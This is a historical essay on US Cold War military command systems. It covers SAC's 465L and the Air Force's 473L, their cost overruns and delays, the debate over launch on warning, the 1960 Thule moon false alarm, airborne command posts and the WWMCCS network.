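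*The Development of JOVIAL* describes a system built from scratch, with a new computer (the AN/FSQ-31), a new operating system and many new programming techniques. The company needed all of these before it could develop the operational program that would process SAC's reports, so a delay in the computer or the compiler held up everything after it. From SAGE, the project inherited the "communication pool", a central description of the data that many programs shared. Without something like it, a programmer who changed how one program recorded a bomber's status could unknowingly break others.

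In July 1963 the Air Force asked the Pentagon for $34 million more than the approved budget. Before the Pentagon could act, the Air Force learned that it would need another $18 million for delays and programming, and that the software might delay the whole system. Berger writes that the System Development Corporation had greatly underestimated the job's technical problems, size and complexity.

SAC also had to abandon its "blue suit" plan, named after the colour of the Air Force uniform. Air Force staff were to take over developing, assembling and maintaining the programs once the system started operating. By the summer of 1963 it was clear that SAC could not do this and would have to keep paying contractors.

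SAC lost flexibility as well as money. 465L gave it more information about its own force than before, but made the rules that produced that information harder to change. In the old control room, a commander who wanted to see his tankers grouped by region could have told a sergeant to redraw the board. With 465L, if the programmers had not allowed for a change, a contractor who understood the programs needed time to write and test a new version. The displays were designed to change format quickly, which would have handled simple requests, but any change to how the computer sorted or compared reports required new programming.

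### What 465L cost and when it arrived

Berger and Wainstein and colleagues give enough dates and estimates to trace the programme's decline.

| Time of estimate | Cost of acquiring the system | First limited use | Full operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1958 | $107 million | October 1960 | January 1963 |
| Autumn 1958 | $138 million | January 1962 | – |
| End of 1959 | $340 million | April 1963 | January 1965 |
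| June 1960 | $388 million | – | – |
| June 1963 | $370 million | October 1963 | – |
| September 1963 | – | December 1963 | March 1965 |
| What happened | – | 14 December 1963 | By January 1968 |

The dates in the first row are Berger's. Wainstein and colleagues put the original targets earlier still, at January 1960 and January 1962.

The Logistics Management Institute, a private agency that studied the programme for the Pentagon in 1963, reported that the estimated cost had risen from $138 million in November 1958 to $370 million in June 1963. The planned time for acquiring the system had grown from 33 months to 63.

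These ratios understate the problem, because the Air Force was now buying much less. In June 1960 it dropped the three overseas switching centres and halved the speed of the links between the rest, from 4,800 bits a second to 2,400. In 1961 it dropped the computers at two of the four headquarters. The $370 million would pay for three computers, two of them at Offutt, whereas the 1958 plan had put computers at all four headquarters for little more than a third of that price.

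The Pentagon caused some of the delay. For fiscal year 1959 the Air Force asked for $29.8 million and got $18 million, with instructions to "fly before you buy". The contractor replied that it could no longer meet the October 1960 date, and raised its price from $107 million to $138 million. The following year the Air Force asked for about $62 million and got permission to commit less than $41 million, and the date slipped by another 15 months. Stretching out a programme usually raises its cost, because the contractor has to keep its staff together for longer.

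The estimate rose by $200 million in the 12 months to October 1959, which a shortage of money can hardly explain. Subcontractors were charging more than expected, and the system was becoming more complicated as people worked out what it had to do. In August 1963, a panel of the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff, reviewed the service's electronic systems and found that many "cost increases" were costs that nobody had properly estimated in the first place. The panel partly blamed industry, but held that the Air Force should have checked the estimates before it built a programme on them. It still thought that SAC needed 465L.

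By September 1963 the Air Force had few options left. The three commands responsible for the programme offered to cancel remote consoles, hold back equipment for some of the missile wings and stop contractors from starting any new computer programs. They admitted that SAC would get a less capable system, somewhat later than planned. In November the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, accepted the reduced configuration and told the Air Force to finish buying it and hand it over.

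On 14 December 1963 SAC received one computer at Offutt and four switching centres. More than 50 remote stations were in place at bases in the United States. SAC immediately began sending a limited amount of real traffic through the network, sharing time with the contractor, who was still testing it.

### Buying a command system like a missile

Two officials drew a more general lesson in 1963. Alexander Flax, by then the Air Force's assistant secretary for research, reluctantly concluded in August that the service's usual ways of acquiring equipment could not cope with the difficulties of 465L. Eugene Fubini, a deputy director of research and engineering in the Pentagon, said the services had been wrong to buy command and control systems as they bought weapons, because the two were "very different".

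A command system is largely a description of how a commander works. It includes someone's answers to questions such as which reports he wants first, when a figure is too old to trust and who may correct it. The commander may not know his own answers until he has used an early version for a while, and the new system will change some of them. A missile designer, by contrast, can work from a short list of requirements, such as range, payload and accuracy. The general who will command the missile has little to add, and engineers can test it without changing how he works.

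Fubini therefore wanted the developer to act like an architect, who asks the client how he lives, tells him what is possible within the budget, and revises the drawings as the client's ideas become clearer. He argued that the developer of a command system needed a "closer and more intimate interface with the user" than the builder of a weapon did.

The history of 465L supports him well on one point. The Air Force had settled on a contractor and a price when the description of how SAC would use the system was only a few weeks old and still preliminary. From then on, whenever SAC learned more about what it needed, the contract had to be changed, which led to arguments and raised the cost.

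The record supports him less on another point. SAC was closely involved in the programme. It had asked for the system, helped to write the first operating concept and repeatedly revised its requirements. In May 1960 SAC and the Air Force's research command presented a configuration that the Air Staff thought "too sophisticated to be financially palatable". Closer contact with the user can make a system more useful, but it also gives the user more chances to ask for additions. An architect has to be able to refuse some of them. In 465L the refusals came mostly from budget officials, who knew what each item cost but could not easily judge which ones a control room could do without.

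In October 1963, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric put much of Fubini's advice into a directive. It applied to the unified and specified commands, the large operational commands that included SAC. They would now submit their own requirements for command and control systems to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon. They would also help decide on design, performance, engineering, procurement, buildings and installation. Most importantly, they would review specifications and plans before their service signed or changed a contract.

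This dealt directly with the mistake of 1958. It came too late for 465L, whose first computer was seven weeks from delivery, but other systems were at an earlier stage. The Air Force alone was developing several, including 473L for its headquarters in the Pentagon. In April 1963 Joseph Imirie, the Air Force's assistant secretary for materiel, had warned that the service was buying and installing such systems faster than it could support them.

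The directive did not stop a commander's needs from changing. A user who reviewed the specifications in 1963 would still get a system designed for his 1963 force, unless the builder could deliver it in small steps and revise each one after people had used it. The Air Force had bought 465L as a whole, with one date for first use and another for completion, and SAC could not learn much from the compiler, the operating system or the main program until all three worked.

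### In service by 1968

The system reached full operation by January 1968, about five years after Berger's original date. It then did the kinds of work SAC had asked for, helping people at the bases submit reports, carrying the reports securely at high speed, and routing, processing and displaying them automatically. Clerks no longer had to copy every message between a teletype and a board, so the queue that had put the control centre hours behind in 1957 should have shrunk considerably.

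No measurement of the finished system's speed appears to be public, so it is unclear how close it came to the promised two minutes. It is also unknown how much checking and correction people did around the system. SAC very likely improved on 90 minutes, and even an average of ten would have given a commander a usable picture within the flight time of a missile.

System 465L's computers were already becoming obsolete. The Air Force asked for new data-processing equipment immediately after the system went into full operation, because designers had chosen the AN/FSQ-31 around 1960 and computers had improved greatly since then. The new machines would again need programs, and people who understood the old ones.

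Wainstein and colleagues describe "endless problems and failures" in SAC's pursuit of better control, and treat 465L as the prime example, with its false starts, technical difficulties and changes of basic concept. They call the technical advances of the period as a whole enormous, but judge that even the successful American command systems up to 1972 often brought little improvement for their cost. That judgement is plausible for 465L, but nobody can really test it without performance figures. If the system did cut the delay from 90 minutes to a few, it greatly improved SAC's knowledge of its own force, and the complaint would be that it cost too much and came too late.

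In 1967, when 465L was close to completion, American commands played through a simulated nuclear crisis in a worldwide exercise called High Heels. Evaluators found that changes in alert status went out rapidly, but requests to release nuclear weapons selectively met major delays while staffs worked on them. Once the national authorities had made a decision, the senior commands took considerable time to reformat the order and send it to their forces. The exercise covered many commands and was not a test of 465L, so SAC may have done better than the rest. Still, the staffs working on requests were slowed by deliberation, which no status display could have done for them, while reformatting orders was clerical work of the kind that SAC had wanted machines to take over in 1954.

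## Fast reaction or a system that survives attack: the American dispute of 1960 to 1963

In the late 1950s American planners saw two ways to cope with a missile flight time of 30 minutes. They could buy sensors, computers and communications fast enough for the President to order a strike before the enemy's warheads landed, a policy called launch on warning. Or they could protect the forces and their commanders well enough to absorb the first strike and respond with what survived, which strategists call riding out an attack. Faster processing and displays are much less useful under the second policy, because the President can wait before responding.

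Few people in authority expected to launch missiles on radar evidence alone. In 1958 General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, guessed that American missiles would probably stay in place until there was "definite proof" of aggression, perhaps even until enemy weapons had exploded. Berger reports that the United States adopted this view as policy and began an expensive programme to harden and disperse its missile sites. The command system did not have the same protection. Power told a congressional committee in January 1959 that without communications, "all I command is my desk". Reports and orders travelled over thousands of miles of ordinary communication lines, so the missiles might survive an attack and never receive an order.

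### The Winter Study Group

In January 1960 the Air Force asked a group of its own people and civilian consultants to examine all its existing and planned command systems from a technical viewpoint. This group, called the Winter Study Group, worked for eight months with the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit engineering company that had grown out of MIT's work on air defence. A. G. Hill of MIT headed the committee that supervised the group.

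In its report of 15 September 1960, the group broadly endorsed automation but held that the right kind depended on the strategy. The country would need one kind of system to respond while Soviet missiles were still in flight, and another to survive an attack and respond deliberately. The group advised against relying entirely on a quick reaction to warning because the chances of "either failing to get warning or 'retaliating' on a false alarm" were too great.

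Even a small chance of mistaking a false alarm for an attack adds up over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system raises a serious false alarm twice a year, and that leaders in a hurry would mistake one such alarm in a hundred for an attack. Over ten years there would be 20 alarms, and the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Leaders who can safely wait have a much better test, because they can see whether explosions follow the alarm.

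The group also saw a danger that the Air Force could end up with systems that suited neither strategy, because they would be too unreliable for a safe launch on warning and too fragile to direct the surviving forces after a first strike. To deal with the shortage of time, it proposed spending money on survival, which would remove the need for "snap judgments", rather than on elaborate electronics to make quick reactions safe.

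A second report of the same month, by the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a research body in the Pentagon, showed how fragile the top of the system was. It estimated that the President would have between zero and about 25 minutes to decide after a warning. The upper figure assumed that every device and procedure worked perfectly and that the enemy made no effective use of submarines or sabotage. As Wainstein and colleagues recount, the analysts counted 14 command centres, from the White House down to the headquarters of the nuclear forces and their alternates, and estimated that about 35 Soviet missiles would have a better than 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. Many of the centres stood next to bases that the Soviet Union would attack anyway, so it might need only seven to 11 extra missiles.

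Estimates of how quickly the weapons could respond to an order ranged from two to 16 minutes. The analysts called comparing them "academic", since every one of these forces could outlast the leaders authorized to use it. The arrangements for replacing those leaders were poor. Officials in the line of succession had a telephone number for a war room in the Pentagon, where the duty officer had to judge whether a caller was the most senior official still able to act. A single mid-ranking officer might therefore in effect choose the President, if the war room survived at all.

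### The moon over Greenland

Twenty days after the Winter Study Group reported, the Air Force's newest warning radar mistook the moon for a missile attack. The radar was at Thule in Greenland, the first site of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which later included Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command history, says Thule had reached initial capability only days before the false alarm.

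Its four fixed reflectors were each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. They sent out two thin fans of radar energy, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7. A missile rising from the Soviet Union would pass through the lower fan and then the upper. The radar measured the missile's distance, direction and speed, and a computer used these measurements to estimate its path. The display at NORAD's centre in Colorado Springs was designed to show where the missiles had come from, where they would land, how many minutes remained until the next impact, and an overall level of alarm.

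On 5 October 1960 the alarm reached level five, the highest at the time. The radar had detected the rising moon, first in its lower fan and 20 minutes later in its upper one. A radio pulse takes about 2.5 seconds to travel to the moon and back, compared with about three hundredths of a second for a missile at the edge of the radar's intended range. If a radar sends out many more pulses before the echo returns, it can match the echo with a later pulse and place the object far too close. This probably happened at Thule, since the engineers' remedy was to keep echoes from the moon out of the computer.

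NORAD's staff doubted the alarm because the computer predicted no points of impact. A real attack that set off a level-five alarm should also have produced a list of them, since a ballistic missile has to come down somewhere. Wainstein and colleagues write that SAC also treated the alarm as false. The 20 minutes between the two reports also suggested a false alarm, because a missile would normally cross the gap between the fans within a few minutes. Ray does not record whether anyone used this clue. It would have come too late to be much help, because BMEWS could be counted on for only 15 minutes' warning.

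Later versions of the story are more dramatic. Time's *Television Actuals*, a review of a television re-creation, describes more than a hundred unknown objects on NORAD's screens and staff who thought of advising Washington to retaliate. Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) gives the computer's certainty of an attack as 99.9 per cent. In Today I Found Out's popular retelling, *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and called off the alert when he heard that Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York. Ray's account includes none of these details. The question about Khrushchev would have been sensible, but the missing impact points are the better-documented reason to doubt the warning.

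Thule was also incomplete. The original plan included large tracking radars, which could follow a suspicious object and so reduce false alarms, but a spending limit had removed them from the site's first phase. Construction of a single tracker began in the month of the moon alarm and ended in July 1961. The Air Force did not declare the site fit for automatic operation until the end of January 1961.

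Vehicles driving near the reflectors and test equipment used to maintain the receivers caused more false alarms. These appeared in only one fan, and NORAD's staff did not react strongly to them. Satellites and their fragments were harder to deal with because they crossed both fans, as a missile would, and engineers needed until July 1961 to filter them out. Engineers corrected each source of error only after it had appeared, and nobody could list the remaining sources in advance.

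A defender of quick reaction could fairly say that the human check worked in October 1960, but it worked partly because the machine's output was inconsistent. A fault that also produced plausible impact points would have been much harder to dismiss, as NORAD found in 1979. The radar was also very new, and the staff may have trusted it less than they would have after five years without an alarm.

### "Must race the enemy missiles"

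Within weeks of John F. Kennedy's inauguration in January 1961, his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told him that the chain of command was "highly vulnerable in almost every link". The new administration also disliked the war plan, which sent every available weapon against its assigned target and could not be stopped once the order had gone out. Kennedy's officials called this "spasm war". They wanted a President to be able to choose a smaller response and to keep control of the forces after the first exchange.

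In a message to Congress on 28 March, Kennedy asked for command arrangements that were "more flexible, more selective, more deliberate". Some weeks later, McNamara told a committee that the country should depend less on forces that needed a "hair-trigger response" to survive, and should have forces that could withstand a massive attack and then act deliberately, under the complete control of the proper authorities.

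By then the Pentagon's directorate of research and engineering had assessed the Air Force's systems against this policy. In April 1961 it found them "large and inflexible". The directorate wrote that the Air Force was gambling on using them before the first Soviet missile landed. The systems had to operate between the identification of an attack and the impact of the warheads, so they "must race the enemy missiles". This would leave the President time only to choose between an all-out response and no response.

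The directorate expected 465L to work as designed unless the United States was attacked. After an attack, the system's value in reorganising the surviving force would "probably be nil". Protecting the computers alone would not help, because they depended on almost the whole peacetime communications network for data. The directorate cited a rough RAND estimate that a network able to survive an attack would cost billions of dollars, at a time when the Air Force was struggling to pay for a programme of less than $400 million.

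The criticism was harsh but largely right about 465L. A status system is useful only while it receives reports, and a few explosions at bases and telephone exchanges could stop most of those reports. The review was less fair in implying that the Air Force had overlooked this weakness.

### The Air Force's case

Air Force planners had studied how a system could survive attack well before the Winter Study Group met. They had concluded that hardening thousands of miles of communications would be prohibitively expensive, and the Eisenhower administration was holding down the defence budget. As a compromise, the Air Force proposed hardening SAC's four main control centres. The Pentagon agreed, but Congress provided no money in 1959.

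The Air Force tried again after September 1960, with a calculation of how many weapons an enemy would need to destroy its control centres. According to Berger, the Soviet Union would need 81 nine-megaton weapons to destroy four hardened centres, and only 12 to destroy the unprotected ones. In May 1961 Brigadier General Gordon Austin told Congress that hardening would greatly improve the chance that at least one senior SAC commander and his control centre survived. But a surviving commander might have been unable to reach his forces. Air Force officials admitted in private that the survival of the land lines between the centres was "very doubtful".

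The stronger part of the Air Force's case concerned the bombers. Missiles in hardened silos or submerged Polaris submarines could wait, but a bomber on a runway could escape destruction only by taking off, so it needed the 15 minutes of warning that BMEWS was supposed to provide. Bombers made up most of the force in 1961, and if the United States had waited, it would have lost nearly all of those on the ground.

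Bombers did allow a compromise, because under positive control SAC could launch them on an uncertain warning if it accepted the loss of some fuel and some risk of accidents. Kennedy accepted this reasoning and proposed raising the share of B-52s on 15-minute alert from a third to a half. His policy still relied on a fast reaction to save the bombers, but it allowed more time to decide whether to use them.

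The Joint Chiefs of Staff raised a further objection in 1961, when McNamara asked them for a doctrine of controlled response with pauses for negotiation. They said the country lacked the warning, defences, protected forces and command system this would require. If the President held back part of the force, he might lose it to the next Soviet attack, or lose the means of giving it orders. They considered a full response the only feasible one until at least the middle of the decade. They were probably right in 1961, but this was an argument for building a better command system, and not all the chiefs thought controlled response was desirable even with one.

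### Simple orders from the air

On 4 May 1961 Joseph Charyk, the under secretary of the Air Force, and Harold Brown, the new head of the research directorate, agreed to divide the work between two systems. 465L would manage the force in peacetime and keep helping after an attack for as long as it survived. A separate post-attack system would be built to survive an attack and would carry "only the most elemental commands". In August the Pentagon gave this second system the highest priority.

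SAC already had the beginnings of it. From July 1960 it had kept a KC-135 jet tanker, converted into a command post, on alert at Offutt. In 42 unannounced tests the aircraft took off an average of 11.4 minutes after the order. Missiles could still have arrived before it took off, and from 3 February 1961 SAC kept one command post in the air all the time. Three aircraft took off each day, and each flew for about eight and a half hours, overlapping with the next by half an hour.

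Every flight carried a general and a team of six: a communications controller, two duty controllers and three radio operators. The general could order the alert bombers into the air and pass on the "go" code. If he could not reach SAC's headquarters or those of its subordinate air forces, he could take command of SAC until he regained contact. In an emergency, three more command aircraft would take off from other bases, and converted B-47 bombers would circle between them as radio relays. By the end of 1963, SAC had 17 command aircraft and 36 relay aircraft.

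The Air Force had also meant to put computers on board. In early 1962 SAC asked for a delay, saying that data processing belonged in an underground centre it hoped to get, and Brockway McMillan, the assistant secretary for research, agreed. He later admitted that the delay had the "unfortunate effect" of stopping all research on the airborne equipment. The Air Force revived the project, then halted the purchase of the computer in November 1963 to test the idea on the ground first. That left the part of SAC's command system most likely to survive an attack with radios and people but no automated data processing.

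Emergency rockets were simpler still. Each was to carry a small transmitter high above the Earth to broadcast a recorded authorisation to bombers over a wide area. Six launches in 1960 showed the idea could work, and one message reached a receiver 1,400 miles away. A first version, using Blue Scout rockets near Offutt, entered service in July 1963. In the test programme, only one of five launches gave a satisfactory transmission, and one of the failures broadcast for less than 13 seconds. The Air Force planned to replace the Blue Scouts with Minuteman missiles, which had a longer range. It was also developing a low-frequency radio that could keep working after nuclear explosions disturbed the upper atmosphere, but in late 1963 it was still arguing over the design.

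These methods lacked much of what 465L was supposed to provide. A recorded "go" message can start a prepared plan after the headquarters has been destroyed, but it cannot include the news that another aircraft has already destroyed a bomber crew's target. The rocket also cannot send back confirmation that the crew heard the message.

### The deep underground centre

The underground centre was meant to hold the people and machines that would not fit into an aircraft. In October 1961 the Air Force proposed a "super hard" facility 3,500 feet down, with 20,000 square feet of working space. SAC seemed lukewarm at first, but by December it strongly supported the centre and wanted to use a train as a command post until the centre was ready. By January it had doubled the planned floor area. Its March 1962 plan, for a site near Pawnee City, Nebraska, would have let 213 people work in complete isolation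 for up to 30 days.

In April the Air Force Council, a committee of senior officers, questioned the idea of the centre. It might survive existing weapons, but nobody could promise that it would survive future ones designed to penetrate the ground. The council also doubted that the country's response should depend on one fortified place. A study group looked at ships, submarines, trucks, blimps and other alternatives, and in July recommended going ahead with the centre.

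The Air Force then spent months arguing about where to build the centre. McMillan wanted to use an old mine at Cripple Creek in Colorado because he expected this to save $22 million and 15 months. SAC thought the mine was too far from Offutt. General Curtis LeMay, by now the Air Force chief of staff, chose Cripple Creek in November 1962, and McNamara approved the plan in principle. The centre would lie more than 4,000 feet underground and cost about $115 million.

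In March 1963 Power told McNamara that he had doubts about the location of the deep centre, and McNamara asked the Joint Chiefs to reconsider. Power told them that if there had to be a centre, it should be at Offutt, where an Air Force panel had already found serious trouble with underground water. Otherwise he preferred aircraft that could stay airborne for long periods. The chiefs withdrew their support in April, McNamara stopped the work on 1 May, and by September SAC said it did not need a deep centre.

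The dispute over the site ended the project, but the council's objection was the better reason to cancel it. A deep centre also depended on antennas and cables near the surface. When officials later considered a deep centre for the President in Washington, they concluded that it would be of limited use because equally durable communications were "simply not realistically available".

### More choices need more information

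A single prearranged response needs very little data. Someone has to establish that an attack above some threshold is under way, the President has to say yes or no, and a short code is enough to send the order. In 1962 new guidance called for a more flexible war plan, which would let the President hold back a reserve, avoid cities or leave out whole countries.

Wainstein and colleagues list some of the choices in a handbook that the Joint Chiefs later prepared for the President. He could attack an enemy's nuclear forces only, add other military targets, or add cities and industry as well. He could also spare or attack the government centres in Moscow and Peking. In a simplified version, the President could leave each country alone or choose one of three sizes of attack, with or without the government centres in its capital. That makes seven options per country and 49 combinations, including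 attacking neither.

The order itself hardly gets longer, since six binary digits can identify any of the 49 options, but the President would need more information to choose among them. He would want to know whether the attack was large or small, deliberate or accidental, and whether it was aimed at cities, bomber bases or the government. He would also need a current account of which American forces could still carry out each option. After the first response and every further exchange, his staff would have to work out what both sides had lost and what remained.

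SAC had wanted computers to do much of this sorting and comparing, but now people would have to do it with damaged communications and, for the first choice, within 15 to 25 minutes. Exercises in the 1960s showed that even with BMEWS and a newer radio system that detected launches beyond the horizon, leaders would have little more than a rough count of warheads, approximate times and areas of impact, and perhaps a crude guess at the country responsible. SAC and the Joint Chiefs had good reason to doubt that anyone could run a selective nuclear war with so little information.

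The demand for deliberate control brought back the need for data processing in the places where it was hardest to provide. Around 1971 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs argued that the President's existing command aircraft, on standby near Washington since 1962, were good only for the "inflexible execution" of a single task in the war plan, and that assessing an attack and choosing among options would take a much bigger plane. That December the Pentagon decided to put the next generation of command posts into Boeing 747s. Some officials still wondered whether even a 747 was large enough or could stay up long enough.

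In April 1972 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group described another weakness of the older aircraft. Those that waited on the ground were on 15-minute alert, but missiles from Soviet submarines could reach every one of their bases in less than 14 minutes.

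## Headquarters computers and the worldwide command system

The general in SAC's airborne command post could do his main job with a radio and a short code. The Washington staffs who helped choose his orders had a less clearly defined job, and from 1959 the Air Force tried to automate much of it. It designed its headquarters system, 473L, to help Pentagon officers compare war plans, find spare aircraft and work out how a crisis in one region would affect readiness in another.

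The Air Force opened a command post in the Pentagon when the Korean War began in June 1950. Two years later its crew began plotting air-defence exercises in grease pencil on a large plexiglass map of North America. Sturm (1967), in *The Air Force Command and Control System, 1950-1966*, an official history, writes that the information was at least several hours old and badly distorted by its passage up the chain of command, though one officer thought the map gave an up-to-date picture of the battle. In 1954 the post's chief, Colonel Joseph Russell, complained that the war room had become a "show place" for long-range presentations. He wanted it to show what the combat commands were doing during a war, but SAC and the Air Defense Command had priority for funding.

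### Questions for a headquarters computer

The designers of 473L studied the questions that came up most often in emergency planning and real emergencies. They wanted a system that could monitor world events and Air Force resources, evaluate and write plans, alert forces, and follow an operation once it began.

Suppose rebels threaten a friendly government. An officer at a console enters a few descriptors, such as the location and type of operation, and the computer lists the emergency plans that fit. He reads their abstracts and picks one. The computer then compares the resources the plan needs with what the situation requires and with the needs of other important plans. Other programs calculate routes, refuelling and deployment schedules. If the resources seem insufficient, the Battle Staff, the officers who advise the chief of staff in an emergency, ask specialists elsewhere in the headquarters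 how to reallocate them.

Nearly all the work the computer did here was calculation or clerical work. A computer can find that two plans need the same 40 transport aircraft, but a person still has to decide which plan can do without them. The official requirement of December 1960 was more ambitious and included enabling "virtually instantaneous decisions".

### Learning on a rented machine

IBM, the main contractor, began in November 1961 with a leased IBM 1401, an ordinary commercial computer. The plan was to add programs in stages, let officers use each one, and apply what they learned to a permanent system with specially developed equipment. All of this would happen in the command post. This approach was close to the one Eugene Fubini recommended in 1963 after the troubles of 465L.

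The early results were encouraging. Most of the first set of programs was in the computer when the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962. The computer held data on aircraft, airfields and the status of forces, along with digests of war plans. Sturm writes that its output helped Air Staff and Joint Staff officers, and Defense and State Department officials, assemble forces for the crisis. He does not estimate how much time it saved.

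The system also created extra work. In January 1964 the command post set up a section to write abstracts of current plans, and it had produced 178 by the end of the year. About 130 officers took the main users' course in 1963, and more than 400 took it in 1964. Officers who already understood operations, personnel or logistics soon became good analysts and programmers, while those with more computing skill but less knowledge of those fields found it harder.

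Exercises exposed a more serious weakness in a program that tracked the movements of tactical and transport aircraft. The program could accept only positive reports of events, and it processed them slowly. Its output was often so late that the command post had to return to manual reporting to keep up.

IBM's remedy was to have the next version compare incoming data with the plan and notify the user only of differences. An officer would no longer have to read through hundreds of flights that were on schedule, but he would depend on somebody's earlier decision about what counted as a difference. If the program failed to flag a delay, the flight would appear to him to be on time.

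### Why the Air Force cancelled the permanent system

The permanent system was to use three L-3055 computers from Librascope, two at the Pentagon and one at the emergency headquarters at Fort Ritchie in Maryland. The first was due by July 1963, but the Air Force did not accept it until October 1964. Even if it had arrived on time, there would have been no room ready for it, because Congress had authorised a new computer room without at first funding it.

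Then the programmers ran into trouble with the equipment. The tape drives were about five years behind the state of the art and could not read or write accurately enough for testing programs. IBM had found in 1963 that the planned disks were too small. Librascope designed a disk with four times the capacity, but the first one arrived in November 1965 and did not work until January 1966. IBM's date for completing the first major set of programs slipped from February 1965 to the spring of 1966, although its staff worked multiple shifts seven days a week. IBM and the Air Force investigated jointly and blamed poor management, overoptimistic estimates and some bad luck.

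In April 1966 the project office asked for more money and a new completion date of November 1967. A committee compared the cost of finishing the L-3055 system, $6.3 million, with the cost of expanding the temporary system, $6.2 million. By then the temporary system ran on an IBM 1410, a larger model than the 1401 that the command post had leased as a stopgap in 1964. The committee warned that even two 1410s would never do everything the L-3055 could.

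The Air Force still chose the 1410, because several of its other headquarters were installing the same machine and nobody could promise that the L-3055's faults would be fixed by the time its programs were ready. Alexander Flax, the assistant secretary who had despaired of the service's purchasing methods in 1963, also raised an objection to special-purpose computers that applied well beyond 473L. Such a machine might eventually meet its specification, but few people outside the project would know how to maintain or program it.

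In August 1966 General John McConnell, the chief of staff, ended the L-3055 project. A contract extension had already brought the cost of acquiring the system to $44.2 million. The programmers could save "little or nothing" of the software, and the Air Force eventually gave the computers to Brigham Young University.

An advantage of the 1410 was that Air Force programmers could extend it themselves, one small program at a time. One program calculated first and last light anywhere in the world, and another estimated how many aircraft a base could handle. A program for analysing air operations in Southeast Asia took about 17 person-months of work. It went into use in October 1965, the same month the Joint Staff completely revised the report that supplied its data.

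By the end of 1966 six Air Force headquarters were using 1410s with programs from 473L. But Tactical Air Command, the first to receive the system, found within three months that it needed changes, and eventually modified practically every program. A senior Air Force planner still thought that borrowing from 473L had given the first two commands automation at least two years sooner than they could have had it otherwise.

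### Letting the staff question the machine

The Southeast Asia program at first offered ten standard summaries, which a user could adjust with nine qualifiers. The programmers had to turn away many requests because the summaries did not cover them or because they required searching too many files by hand. In the summer of 1966 they added a query language, a set of commands for requesting particular data. An officer could then ask for any combination of the 67 items in the combat reports, as long as the answer fitted on a line of 132 characters.

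This gave officers back some of the control that SAGE and 465L had moved to programmers. An officer who doubted a total could ask for the figures behind it without waiting for someone to write a new program. In the model from the first section, that shortens r, the time it takes to resolve an anomaly.

Interactive computing was an active research subject at the time. The Air Force and MITRE planned a congress on information systems for November 1966, but postponed it to comply with a presidential order to cut spending. The papers appeared in Walker (1967), *Information System Science and Technology*. J. K. Summers and E. Bennett reported on AESOP-A, a prototype that people could question and control on-line. Other contributors discussed communicating with computers in ordinary language and through drawings. Joseph Carley, who had led the Air Force group planning the six-headquarters system,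 wrote about command systems from the user's point of view.

Lewis Clapp, of the Computer Research Corporation, was less confident. He described a manager who makes major decisions each morning from computer reports, with only a vague idea of how the information was gathered or processed. Such a manager cannot use the results selectively or allow for the system's faults. Clapp compared giving him a large information system to sending a blindfolded man down a Los Angeles freeway at 80 miles an hour.

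Direct questioning answers part of this objection. If a screen shows 12 aircraft ready at a base, an officer with a query language can ask when each report came in, and may discover that four of the reports are two days old. But he has to think to ask, and the system must have kept the dates. He also has to know what the designer meant by "ready". Clapp noticed that clients and designers often used the same words for quite different things, and a faster exchange with the computer does not reveal those differences.

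He also warned that search methods that worked on a few hundred items often failed on tens of thousands. A headquarters could test its query programs on its own files, but Washington was by then trying to connect the files of headquarters worldwide.

### Thirty-seven activities under one name

The Air Force had expected to link 473L to SAGE and 465L, so that its headquarters would receive data directly from the forces. A Pentagon directive of October 1962 ended that plan. It set up the World Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS) to join American command centres, computers and communications in a single system for the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs. SAGE and 465L would now serve the operational commanders and report to the new national centre, and Air Force headquarters would have to get its data another way.

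WWMCCS began as a name for systems that already existed or that the services were already building. Wainstein and colleagues count 37 activities in it in 1968, spread across several independent subsystems. If every activity had exchanged data directly with every other, engineers would have had to make 666 pairs compatible (37 × 36 / 2). Few activities needed that many connections, and a common format would have greatly reduced the work, but someone needed the authority to impose one. Until 1970, no single official was responsible for the whole system. This was intentional and resulted from a clash of interests between the services and the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

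Three incidents drew attention to failures in American military communications. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty during the Arab-Israeli war. Orders for the ship to leave the area had been delayed, sent the wrong way round the world and then delivered to the wrong addressees. Communications also failed badly when North Korea captured another intelligence ship, the Pueblo, in January 1968, and when it shot down a Navy EC-121 reconnaissance aircraft in April 1969. None of these cases involved the systems for commanding nuclear forces, so they are weak evidence of how those systems would have performed, but they did make officials question what the country was getting for its money.

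The Nixon administration asked a group of prominent citizens, the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, to review the Pentagon's organisation. In its July 1970 report, the panel criticised the loose management of WWMCCS and put annual spending on command, control and telecommunications at between $2 billion and $4 billion. In a secret section, it doubted that a President could be sure an attack was in progress before any nuclear weapon had exploded. It also expected that, once an attack had begun, there would be little or no way to get him information in time for a rapid decision.

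### HIGH HEELS 67

The best evidence on how the staffs themselves performed comes from HIGH HEELS 67, the simulated crisis in which requests for selective nuclear release had met major delays. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group analysed the staffs' procedures. HIGH HEELS was a regular series, and papers on the 1969 exercise show how it worked. Barringer (1969), a Pentagon official, explained in a note on the plans that staffs exchanged messages from their command posts for nine days while the forces stayed where they were. A Joint Staff paper, *Impact of Exercise HIGH HEELS on Plan for Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), adds that the evaluators had observers around the world.

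In the 1967 exercise, the staffs generally kept low-priority messages under control, but their procedures seemed inadequate for the increase in urgent ones. A priority system works by making some messages wait. Suppose a circuit can carry 60 messages an hour and 100 arrive each hour. If 20 are urgent, they can all go promptly, but if 80 are urgent, the urgent queue grows by 20 an hour even if nobody sends any routine messages.

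Orders to change alert levels went out quickly, but the way commanders carried them out did not ensure that their commands met the common standards of readiness. A display in Washington could therefore have shown two commands at the same alert level when one was less prepared than the other.

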